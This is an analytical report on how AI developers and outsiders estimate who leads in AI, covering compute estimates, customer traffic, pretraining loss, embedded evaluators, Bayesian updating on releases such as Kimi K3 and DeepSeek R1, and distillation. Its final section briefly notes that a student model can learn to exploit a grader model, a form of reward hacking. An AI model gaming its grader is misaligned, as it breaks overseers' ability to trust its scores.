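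How long a model stays unreleased is a poor guide to the internal lead. Model 2 finished training in July and was still unreleased in November, but Anthropic released other models in the meantime, so its best public model was never four months behind. ChinaTalk's two-month allowance for unreleased American models is therefore somewhat longer than any of these figures suggest. But the figures all come from Anthropic, the only company METR investigated, and Chinese developers' unreleased models could make the real lag shorter.

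### Chips, data centres and training compute

A large training run is hard to hide because it needs tens of thousands of chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. An analyst can lawfully consult company accounts, planning applications, power contracts, customs records and commercial satellite photographs, and calculate the most compute a training run could have used. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the developer achieves 40% of that speed in practice. In 100 days the data centre can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.

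The developer may use much less than this on any one model, because it also uses the same chips to answer customers' requests and run experiments. It may use more by renting chips from a cloud company, possibly in another country. A new data centre reveals little about a rival's present models, because it is built many months before the models trained in it are released.

Outsiders can estimate the training compute of an open-weight model more directly. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, counting only the parameters that the model uses for that token. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, which gives Epoch AI's figure of about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters, and many developers of open models publish the number of tokens. The developers of the best closed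 models usually publish neither, so outsiders can estimate compute more accurately for Chinese models than for American ones.

Even an accurate compute figure is weak evidence of ability, as these estimates show:

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Epoch AI's confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
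| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 |

Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 score within a point of each other, although xAI used about 120 times as much compute as DeepSeek if the estimates are right. GPT-4 took more than three times as much compute to train as Kimi K2.5 but scores 22 points lower, because training methods improved greatly in the three years between them.

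A follower that relies on compute figures can also misjudge the leader. According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration over the past year. A rival that tracked only Anthropic's compute would have missed the acceleration.

### Papers, people, leaks and customer traffic

Published papers show that a method worked, and open weights let anyone test the result. Both reflect past work, since a team finishes a project before releasing it. Developers also tend to leave out failed experiments and the details of their best training data. If a developer stops publishing on a topic, it may have found something valuable or given up.

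Job advertisements, author lists and professional profiles show what a rival is working on. A company can also hire a rival's former engineers and use their general skills, but not any confidential documents they bring with them. It can learn little about a rival's results from staff numbers, however. METR could see which employees Anthropic credited with which advances, according to thezvi, but outsiders can only guess. Departures are even harder to interpret, because a researcher may leave after a project fails or because its success brought a better offer elsewhere.

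Leaks sometimes reveal what public evidence cannot. Leaked information indicated that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of Anthropic models called Capybara, larger and more capable than the Opus models, which would help explain Mythos Preview's jump in ability. It is generally lawful to read a leak printed in a newspaper, but not to pay an employee to break a confidentiality agreement. Leaks can mislead because they are partial and hard to check, and because a company can leak something deliberately.

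Customer traffic, by contrast, lets one developer see what another is working on. Anthropic detected MiniMax's data collection before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic identified MiniMax from details of the requests and the computers that sent them, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product roadmap. The requests also showed what each Chinese developer was trying to improve. MiniMax's requests covered coding agents and the use of software tools. Moonshot's covered these as well as computer vision and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so that it could use the grades in training.

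A developer can lawfully search its own records for customers who break its terms of service. A cloud company would have a much weaker legal justification for reading its clients' confidential requests to learn their plans. Only a developer whose models are worth copying gets evidence about rivals from its customer records, and followers have nothing equivalent on Anthropic.

The traffic shows what a rival wants its model to learn, but not how well the model learns it, and a developer that relies on its own research produces no such traffic. Attributions can also be wrong, because Chinese developers used resellers that mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions, but outsiders cannot check them without the underlying records. Anthropic also had an interest in the findings, which it used to argue for export controls.

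### Publishing pretraining loss

A developer can also publish figures about its unreleased models. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI did this for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that all developers measure progress by perplexity. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing the company's record would give competitors a clearer idea of its position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this.

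To measure perplexity, a developer runs the model on text that it has kept out of training and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, and

perplexity = e^loss.

OpenAI reports the loss, which it calls log-perplexity, on code from its own internal software. Lower values mean better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* gives values of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model with which OpenAI began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically assigned the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

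Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. Loss suits this purpose in some ways, because a developer can measure it before deciding whether to release a model, and the result does not depend on how well an evaluator has set up a test of long tasks.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis of OpenAI's record for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Their chart also includes an internal OpenAI model, which they left out of the calculation. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, this model's loss is even lower than GPT-6.2's, so OpenAI has a stronger pretrained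 model than the ones it sells.

The record is much harder to convert into a lead in months. A rival whose loss was 0.02 higher than OpenAI's on the same text would be 11 months behind at the earlier rate and less than seven weeks behind at the recent one. It is also unclear whether the recent rate will last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation for it based on public information. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas and used computing capacity that had become available in the meantime. That would produce one burst of progress, not necessarily a permanently faster pace.

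OpenAI likewise attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A competitor therefore learns that OpenAI sped up in 2026, but not how long it can keep this up.

Comparing models from two companies is even harder, because the companies measure loss on different text and divide that text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage of code equally well, with a total loss of 180. If one model divides the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 225, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.80. That difference is larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would correct for the different tokens, but a model would still do better on text that resembles its training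 data.

The same problem may affect OpenAI's own curve, since the company divides text differently for GPT-4o than for GPT-4. thezvi mentions this concern and Toby Ord's suspicion that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts Ord's explanation, but OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out text set is small.

Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever earns a high score. thezvi points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, the ECI score of OpenAI's models rose from 126.0 to 153.7. A rival that had seen only the loss figures would have concluded that OpenAI had made almost no progress.

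Twelve days after OpenAI published its loss curve, Anthropic published its own. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to work on shared measures but objected to basing a limit on loss. Kaplan argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Such a shift would also make a lead harder to estimate, because loss does not measure that stage of training, and the published figures would become less informative just as people began to rely on them.

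Kaplan presents the two companies' curves on separate charts. An outsider can compare the curves' shapes but cannot tell from them which company is ahead. Finding out would require both companies to measure their models on the same new text and divide the results by the text's length in characters.

### What can evaluators inside a company report?

An outside evaluator can examine evidence that a developer would never publish. Anthropic gave METR test scores, records of training compute and efficiency improvements, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with staff. In a few cases, Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share even with METR. According to thezvi, METR then submitted a report of roughly 100 pages, which Anthropic shortened for publication.

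METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) sets out what METR could publish. Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether a finding depended on it, and could share its most general conclusions about risk. Readers cannot see the removed evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations, so they cannot tell how differently another evaluator might have read it.

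That investigation is separate from the newer practice of embedding evaluators inside a company for a longer period. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

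These evaluators can tell the public whether a company's account of its own progress is accurate, but they are less likely to reveal who is ahead. METR now has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so it may come to know both companies' positions better than either knows the other's. However, each company can redact its own confidential information, and an exact comparison with a competitor would include a good deal of that information.

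### When does a developer gain by misleading its rivals?

Much of what outsiders hear about a developer's position comes from the developer. For example, DeepSeek's technical report for its V4 models puts them about three to six months behind the frontier. That falls between the two months implied by DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks and CAISI's estimate of eight months.

DeepSeek can lose customers by admitting to any lag, so the lower end of its estimated range is fairly credible. There is less reason to trust the upper end, because a longer lag would have been more embarrassing to admit. DeepSeek's motives may also have been mixed, since a Chinese developer's claim to have caught up might attract buyers but might also prompt the US to tighten its chip restrictions. And DeepSeek could compare its models only with those it knew about, so its estimate leaves out whatever American companies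 had not announced.

A developer usually gains by overstating its position when it needs customers, investors or recruits, and by understating it when it wants to avoid regulation or when a more accurate account would push rivals to work faster. It often has both motives at once. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during METR's investigation, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and rapid progress tends to impress investors. But the company's public risk report in August gave a cautious account of its progress.

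The public version of that report stated that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader could not have known how close to two that estimate was.

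The difference affected a judgement about safety. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Silence is the hardest signal to interpret. A standard argument in economics, known as unravelling, holds that a company's silence should reveal a poor result. Suppose every developer has taken the same test and can publish either its true score or nothing. The developer with the best score publishes it. Outsiders then assume the silent ones did worse, so the second-best developer gains by publishing too. This continues until only the developer with the worst score has any reason to stay silent.

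The argument fails for unreleased models, because publication can help rivals and outsiders do not know whether there is a new model to report on. A developer may therefore keep quiet whether it has excellent results or nothing to show. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report because the details could help rivals. That is a good reason to withhold evidence of a large lead, but a developer with a small lead could give the same reason.

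Secrecy of this kind also hurts the developers themselves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that mutual pacing is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden until deployment. Pachocki's decision is easier to interpret than most company statements because OpenAI gave competitors useful information without any promise that they would do the same. Even so, OpenAI chose the measure, the text and the date, and it published when its curve was improving faster than ever.

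## How should an estimate change when a rival releases a surprising model?

Developers keep models private for weeks or months, so outsiders learn about their progress in jumps. Occasionally a jump looks large enough to overturn every earlier estimate of the lag. How far the estimate should move depends on how confident people were in it beforehand and how much better one explanation fits the new evidence than another.

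### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. To find how probable a hypothesis is after some evidence, multiply its earlier probability by the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divide by the overall chance of seeing the evidence. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

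P(H) is called the prior, P(E | H) the likelihood and P(H | E) the posterior.

Suppose an outsider estimates from a follower's past releases that it is 8 months behind the leader with probability 0.7 and 3 months behind with probability 0.3. The follower's new model then takes first place on a public leaderboard. A follower 3 months behind would achieve this with probability 0.7, and one 8 months behind with probability 0.3, perhaps by training the model for that kind of task. The products 0.3 × 0.7 and 0.7 × 0.3 are equal, so each hypothesis now has a probability of 0.5.

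Next the model does poorly on a held-out test. The likelihood of this is 0.6 if the follower is 8 months behind and 0.15 if it is 3 months behind. Each gap had a probability of 0.5 before the test, so the products are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. The probability that the follower is 3 months behind falls to 0.075 / (0.3 + 0.075) = 0.2.

| Evidence so far | Probability of 8 months | Probability of 3 months | Average lag |
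|---|---|---|---|
| Past releases only | 0.7 | 0.3 | 6.5 months |
| Plus first place on a public leaderboard | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 months |
| Plus a poor result on a held-out test | 0.8 | 0.2 | 7 months |

The outsider now expects a longer lag than before the release, even though the model topped a leaderboard. Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, and the held-out test favors a longer lag by 4 to 1, while the leaderboard favors a shorter one by 7 to 3.

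A common mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose that, before the held-out result arrives, a second leaderboard with similar tasks also ranks the model first. If the outsider applies the likelihoods of 0.3 and 0.7 again, the probability of a 3-month lag rises from 0.5 to 0.7. But a model that has topped one leaderboard will probably top a similar one whatever its lag. If the chance of topping the second is 0.9 for a model 3 months behind and 0.8 for one 8 months behind, the probability should rise only to 0.53. Better evidence doesn't remove the error. The poor held-out result lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.37, when it should be about 0.2.

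Disappointing releases are evidence too. If the model had failed to top the first leaderboard, the probability of a 3-month lag should have fallen from 0.3 to about 0.16. Someone who revises the estimate only after impressive releases will gradually come to believe that the follower has caught up, even if its lag never changes.

### Kimi K3: the first two days

Before July 2026, most people who followed the question thought that Chinese models were at least half a year behind American ones. Policymakers had heard that the gap was six to 12 months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called six to eight months the conventional wisdom, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Gordon (2026) writes in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that analysts did not expect a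 Chinese model as powerful as Claude Fable 5 until early 2027.

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. The first striking results came from Arena, a site where people compare two models' work without knowing which model produced it. K3 took first place in front-end coding, the building of the parts of a website that users see. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 scored 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. On the chess-style scale that such rankings use, a 48-point lead means that people preferred K3's work to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. That preference is modest and partly a matter of taste. In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 finished above Claude Opus 4.8 and tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

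A day later, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57 on its Intelligence Index. That put it in third place, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and one point ahead of Opus 4.8.

Moonshot claimed less for its model than commentators did. Its launch post, *Kimi K3*, acknowledged that the model's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that the model had been available for only hours and that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability, but Axios then ran the headline "China just erased America's AI lead". Gordon's article began by asking what would follow if Moonshot's claims held up, but a few paragraphs later it referred to the "revelation" that a Chinese developer had built a Mythos-level model. Fedasiuk published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".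 *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that by 20 July analysts were talking of a gap of "weeks".

Such articles relied largely on the same few sources, namely Arena's votes, Artificial Analysis's index and Moonshot's own benchmarks, so five of them together were weaker evidence than a reader might have thought. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi complains that Axios treated K3's position on Arena alone as proof that the American lead was gone, and that this style of argument has repeatedly convinced people in Washington.

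### Kimi K3: the harder tests

K3's results on harder tests were much less impressive. On the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, K3 solved about 39% of the problems, while some American models solved close to 90%.

On 23 July, a week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint tests of K3's hacking ability. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never achieved full code execution, the most serious outcome, in 41 attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 20 successes. Luck cannot explain this gap, since even a model that succeeded 7% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of failing all 41 attempts.

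K3 was still clearly better than GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking and scored 24% on ExploitBench in these tests. In the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, K3 reached step 17, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had done so in six and seven.

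The ExploitBench results were informative because Moonshot had not chosen the subject. As scaling01 noticed, none of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement covered hacking, and the only mathematics among them was fairly easy. ExploitBench is public, though, so the results lack the advantage of a held-out test.

But the results are weaker evidence of K3's overall lag than the large differences suggest. One commentator whom thezvi quotes wondered whether open-weight models are weak at hacking because their developers train them on the outputs of American models, which refuse to help with it. If so, K3's poor hacking results would be about as likely with an overall lag of three months as with one of eight, and they should barely change an estimate of that lag.

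K3 did not always do poorly on private tests either. On AA-Briefcase, a set of long office tasks that Artificial Analysis keeps entirely private, K3 scored 1,543, second only to Fable 5 at 1,574. But according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

### How far behind was Kimi K3?

scaling01 calculated K3's lag in several ways. The simplest was to find the American models that scored just above and just below it and see how long ago they had come out. The other was to compare trend lines fitted to each country's best models.

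| Quantity | From neighbouring models | From trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Lag on Artificial Analysis's index | About 1.5 months | 2.9 months |
| Lag on the ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |
| Catch-up time to Mythos Preview, on the ECI | – | 11 months |

The 11 months run from Mythos Preview's announcement in April, and the forecast has a 90% range of roughly nine to 14 months.

scaling01 trusts the ECI more because tasks for agents and short programming problems make up 58% of the other index, and these are among K3's strengths. The early forecasts of K3's ECI score support this choice. Converting its Artificial Analysis score gave a forecast of 158.3, and scaling01's readers expected 158 to 159. The preliminary score, calculated from actual benchmark results, was 155.5. At the frontier's usual 14 points a year, the forecast from the leaderboard was about two and a half months too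 generous.

K3's true lag was therefore probably around five months, which neither hypothesis in the invented example allows. A realistic estimate spreads probability over every possible lag. If the prior and the new measurement both follow bell curves, with averages m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, Bayes' rule gives a weighted average:

new estimate = (m₁/s₁² + m₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²).

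When an earlier estimate is combined with a new measurement, the less certain of the two gets less weight. Suppose someone expected a lag of 7 months, give or take 2, and then read a measurement of 5 months, give or take 1.5. The combined estimate is 5.7 months.

Someone who had followed the releases earlier in 2026 had even less reason to change their mind. Epoch AI had already put the average lag of open-weight models at four months, and Kimi K2.6 had been only about five months behind in April. Much of the surprise in July came from out-of-date beliefs. thezvi, whose median guess for K3's lag was six months, points out that the model's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

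By mid-September K3 had dropped from third to ninth place on Artificial Analysis's index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had overtaken it. The drop does not prove that K3 had been overrated. The top three models in July were within three points of one another, so a handful of slightly better models could push K3 down six places without its lag growing much. Both its third place and its ninth were therefore weak evidence of how far it lagged.

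US officials reacted before the hacking results could have influenced them. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), published the same day as those results, reports that President Trump was threatening to block American access to Chinese models. Earlier that week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions over alleged intellectual property theft.

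### DeepSeek R1 and the $6 million model

The reaction to K3 resembled the one in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. R1 was cheap, free to use in an app and close to the best American models on some tasks. Technology shares fell sharply, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17% of its value in one day.

R1 was a strong model, but it had not caught up with OpenAI. It scores 139.3 on the Epoch AI index, above OpenAI's o1-mini, which was four months old at the time, and below o1, which scores 142.7 and which OpenAI had released in full five weeks earlier. Eleven days after R1, OpenAI released o3-mini, which scores 141.0.

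The cost impressed people most. The figure they quoted, about $6 million, came from DeepSeek's report on V3, the model from which it built R1. It covered the computing for V3's final training run, priced as if DeepSeek had rented the chips at $2 an hour. It did not cover earlier research and experiments, salaries, or the further training that turned V3 into R1. thezvi notes that people nevertheless compared it with the entire budgets of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On a like-for-like comparison, DeepSeek had still spent less, but the difference was far smaller.

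DeepSeek was efficient. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a seventh of Epoch's more speculative figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was seven months older and scores 9 points lower. It was a mistake to treat this efficiency as evidence of DeepSeek's position, because a follower can train models with little compute and still be months behind.

Other features of the release made R1 look better than it was. The app showed users the model's reasoning, which most people had never seen before. DeepSeek also released R1 quickly, with known flaws it fixed in a new version in May, whereas American developers spent longer on testing. R1 also arrived just before several American releases. In thezvi's view, it was very clear within two weeks that the American developers were still ahead.

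### Two code reds

Surprises also happen between companies in the same country. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and in early December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising and on agents for shopping and health.

This time the leaderboards correctly showed who was ahead. Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 on the ECI, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released five days earlier, scores 150.2. Their error ranges barely overlap. At 14 points a year, the gap equals about three months of progress.

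OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. It scores 152.0, with an error range that overlaps widely with Gemini's. Developers cannot train and test a flagship model from scratch in three weeks, so GPT-5.2 must have been well into development when Google announced Gemini 3 Pro. Judging OpenAI by GPT-5.1 that November therefore meant comparing Google's newest work with a model OpenAI had already improved on.

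Google declared its own code red in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google already had strong language models but had not offered the general public a chatbot. It therefore learned more from ChatGPT about what customers wanted than about OpenAI's technical lead, and a benchmark would not have measured what made the release surprising.

A company can sensibly declare a code red even when the bad news is probably exaggerated. If responding means delaying a project at a cost of $10 million, and failing to respond to a real threat would cost $200 million, the company should respond whenever the threat has more than a 5% chance of being real. A code red therefore doesn't show that the company's managers were sure they had fallen behind.

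### Release dates and the best of many followers

R1, Gemini 3 Pro and K3 each came out shortly before a rival's next model, and that timing alone made them look stronger. A leader that gains 14 ECI points a year and releases a model every three months adds 3.5 points each time. The follower therefore looks 3.5 points closer the day before a release than the day after. Rankings have the same problem. Measuring the lag in months avoids it, although the lag still drops whenever the follower releases a better model.

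Releases also come in clusters. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) describes the launches of Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6, Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 between 8 and 16 July. In early June only two developers had a model above 50 points on the index, and by 17 July six did. An outsider can allow for this clustering by comparing a new model with the leader's trend line on the same date, or by waiting a few weeks for the leader's next release.

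Estimates can also be biased because people pay attention to whichever follower has just done best. Suppose eight followers are equally good, and each one's measured ECI score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, about the uncertainty in K3's preliminary score. The highest of the eight scores will be nearly 2 points too high on average, equal to about a month and a half of progress. The leader's score is inflated too if it is the best of several, but by less if there are fewer contenders. With three equally good leaders, it is about 1.1 points too high on average, which leaves an error in the gap equal to about three weeks of progress.

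Part of an unusually good result is probably luck, so the same developer's next model will tend to look less exceptional. The best follower's score still matters, because a country's position depends on its best developer and some followers really are better than others.

The same logic applies over time. thezvi lists ten releases between R1 and K3 that might have become another "DeepSeek moment". If each had a 10% chance of looking like a breakthrough by luck alone, the chance that at least one would was 65%.

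### A faster trend or a lucky release?

A surprising model may be an outlier, or it may be the first sign that the follower has started to improve faster. Real changes of trend are rare. In roughly five years, scaling01 counts one clear case, the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, and one arguable case, when AI agents took off with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

Suppose one surprising release in 20 marks a change of trend. Suppose also that a model this far above the old trend line appears 60% of the time if the trend has changed and 10% of the time if it has not. After one such model, the probability of a change rises from 5% to 24%. A second such model, from a different developer, would raise it to about 65%.

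Even a large change in the pace of progress can take months to show up in a single model's score. Epoch AI found an extra 8 ECI points a year for reasoning models, which is two-thirds of a point a month. K3's preliminary score had a 90% margin of about 2 points either way, so a change of that size would have had to last more than three months before one score with that margin could reveal it.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 23 October, but it was a poor test of whether K3 had been an outlier. It is K3 with further training (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), so it shares whatever was unusually good about the original. K3 was the largest open-weight model so far, at 2.8 trillion parameters. thezvi attributes much of its improvement to size and doubts that Moonshot can repeat the step soon.

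K3.1 Pro's scores also depended heavily on the test. It scored 55 on the old version of the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Four days after the model's release, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version in which tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the weight. K3.1 Pro scored 46 on it, and the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one grew from 3 points to 12.

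This may be weaker evidence than it looks that public tests had overstated K3.1 Pro's ability, because Artificial Analysis also replaced several tasks and changed their weights. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of expert questions, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. But K3.1 Pro came first of all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test that both versions of the index include.

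EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* reports that in early December Artificial Analysis's new Progress Index, which tracks models over time on one scale, put K3.1 Pro level with an American model released 93 days before it. That lag would be shorter than K3's on the ECI, but the two figures come from different scales. A new model that Moonshot trains from scratch, or an equally strong one from another Chinese developer, would be much better evidence of a faster trend.

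## How do developers copy a leader's methods and abilities?

When a follower starts to improve faster, the cause may be its own research or another developer's. A follower can copy a leader in many ways, from noticing that a new kind of model works to stealing the finished model. More direct copying generally saves more work, but even a stolen model would not supply the chips and know-how to train its successor.

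### Published results, open weights and people

A follower benefits just from learning that a method works. Suppose five research directions look equally promising, only one will succeed, and each costs $20 million to test. A developer that tries them one after another spends $60 million on average, including the one that works. A follower that can tell from the leader's product which direction succeeded spends $20 million. It still has to work out the method for itself. For example, OpenAI kept o1's training method secret, but anyone could see that the model took far longer to answer questions than earlier models did.

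Developers also learn methods from published papers. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company taught a model to reason, including the algorithm, the rewards, the number of attempts per question and the number of training steps. About three months later, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveyed other researchers' many attempts to reproduce the work. DeepSeek's paper saved them the search for a method, but they still needed chips, training questions and a good model to start from.

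Several teams in the survey started with small open-weight models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason. One of them, Skywork, raised such a model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, from 55.5% to 69.8%. Anyone who downloads a model gets all of that version's abilities and avoids the whole cost of pretraining. However, they do not usually get the training data, and they depend on the original developer for the next version.

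Western developers often copy Chinese models in this way, because the best American models are closed and many of the best Chinese ones are open. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a report for a US congressional commission, says that Alibaba's Qwen models have over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital worries that Western start-ups and researchers depend on Chinese models, using each new one as a base, a teacher and a source of training data. If China stopped releasing its best models, the start-ups' existing products would keep working but gradually fall behind.

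Hiring the leader's employees gives a follower knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a huge training run from breaking. This can save the follower months of repeating the leader's mistakes. But new employees cannot bring the leader's chips, and their knowledge goes out of date as the leader moves on. There is little public evidence of how much Chinese developers gain from hiring. They have many people to recruit. According to Hindustan Times, more than half of the top AI researchers, judging by papers at the field's main conference, are of Chinese origin.

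### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model (the student) to copy the behaviour of a stronger model (the teacher) without copying the method that produced that behaviour.

In the original version, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Write p(x) for the teacher's probability of token x, q(x) for the student's, and y for the token that actually comes next in the training text. Training adjusts the student to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over the whole text:

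L = λ Σₓ p(x) ln[p(x) / q(x)] + (1 − λ)(−ln q(y)).

The first part measures how much the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's, and is zero when they are identical. If the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum in the first part is 0.085. The second part is the ordinary pretraining loss. The developer sets the balance between the two parts by choosing λ, a number between 0 and 1.

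These probabilities carry more information than the text because they also show which tokens the teacher nearly chose. The method works well for making small models that cost little to run. DistilBERT, a student of Google's language model BERT, is 40% smaller and 60% faster and keeps 97% of its teacher's language understanding, according to *Language Models for Materials Discovery and Sustainability* (2025). But the developer needs the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and companies that sell access to closed models typically provide only text or the probabilities of a few likely tokens.

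A simpler version needs only the text. The developer sends the teacher questions, saves its answers and fine-tunes the student on them. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the loss is

L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | question, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Over enough answers, this pushes the student towards the teacher's probabilities. Each answer is only one sample of what the teacher might have written, though, so the student needs more data. At Alibaba Cloud, Yan, Liu and colleagues refined this approach in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026). Their student has 4 billion parameters and outperforms several models of around 32 billion.

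The same loss works on reasoning traces, which are usually more valuable than answers. The answer to a competition problem may be a single number, while the trace shows how the teacher model set up the problem, detected a mistake and tried another approach. Leading American developers therefore hide their models' full traces. Anthropic has Claude summarize its reasoning, partly to make copied text less useful for training.

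A developer can also use the stronger model as a grader. The student writes several answers, the teacher scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kind more likely. DeepSeek did this with its own models when it trained R1. It had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers, and used 66,000 pairs to train a model that scored R1's answers for helpfulness. A student can learn to exploit such a grader instead of improving. DeepSeek found that this could happen if it trained on these scores for too long, so it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

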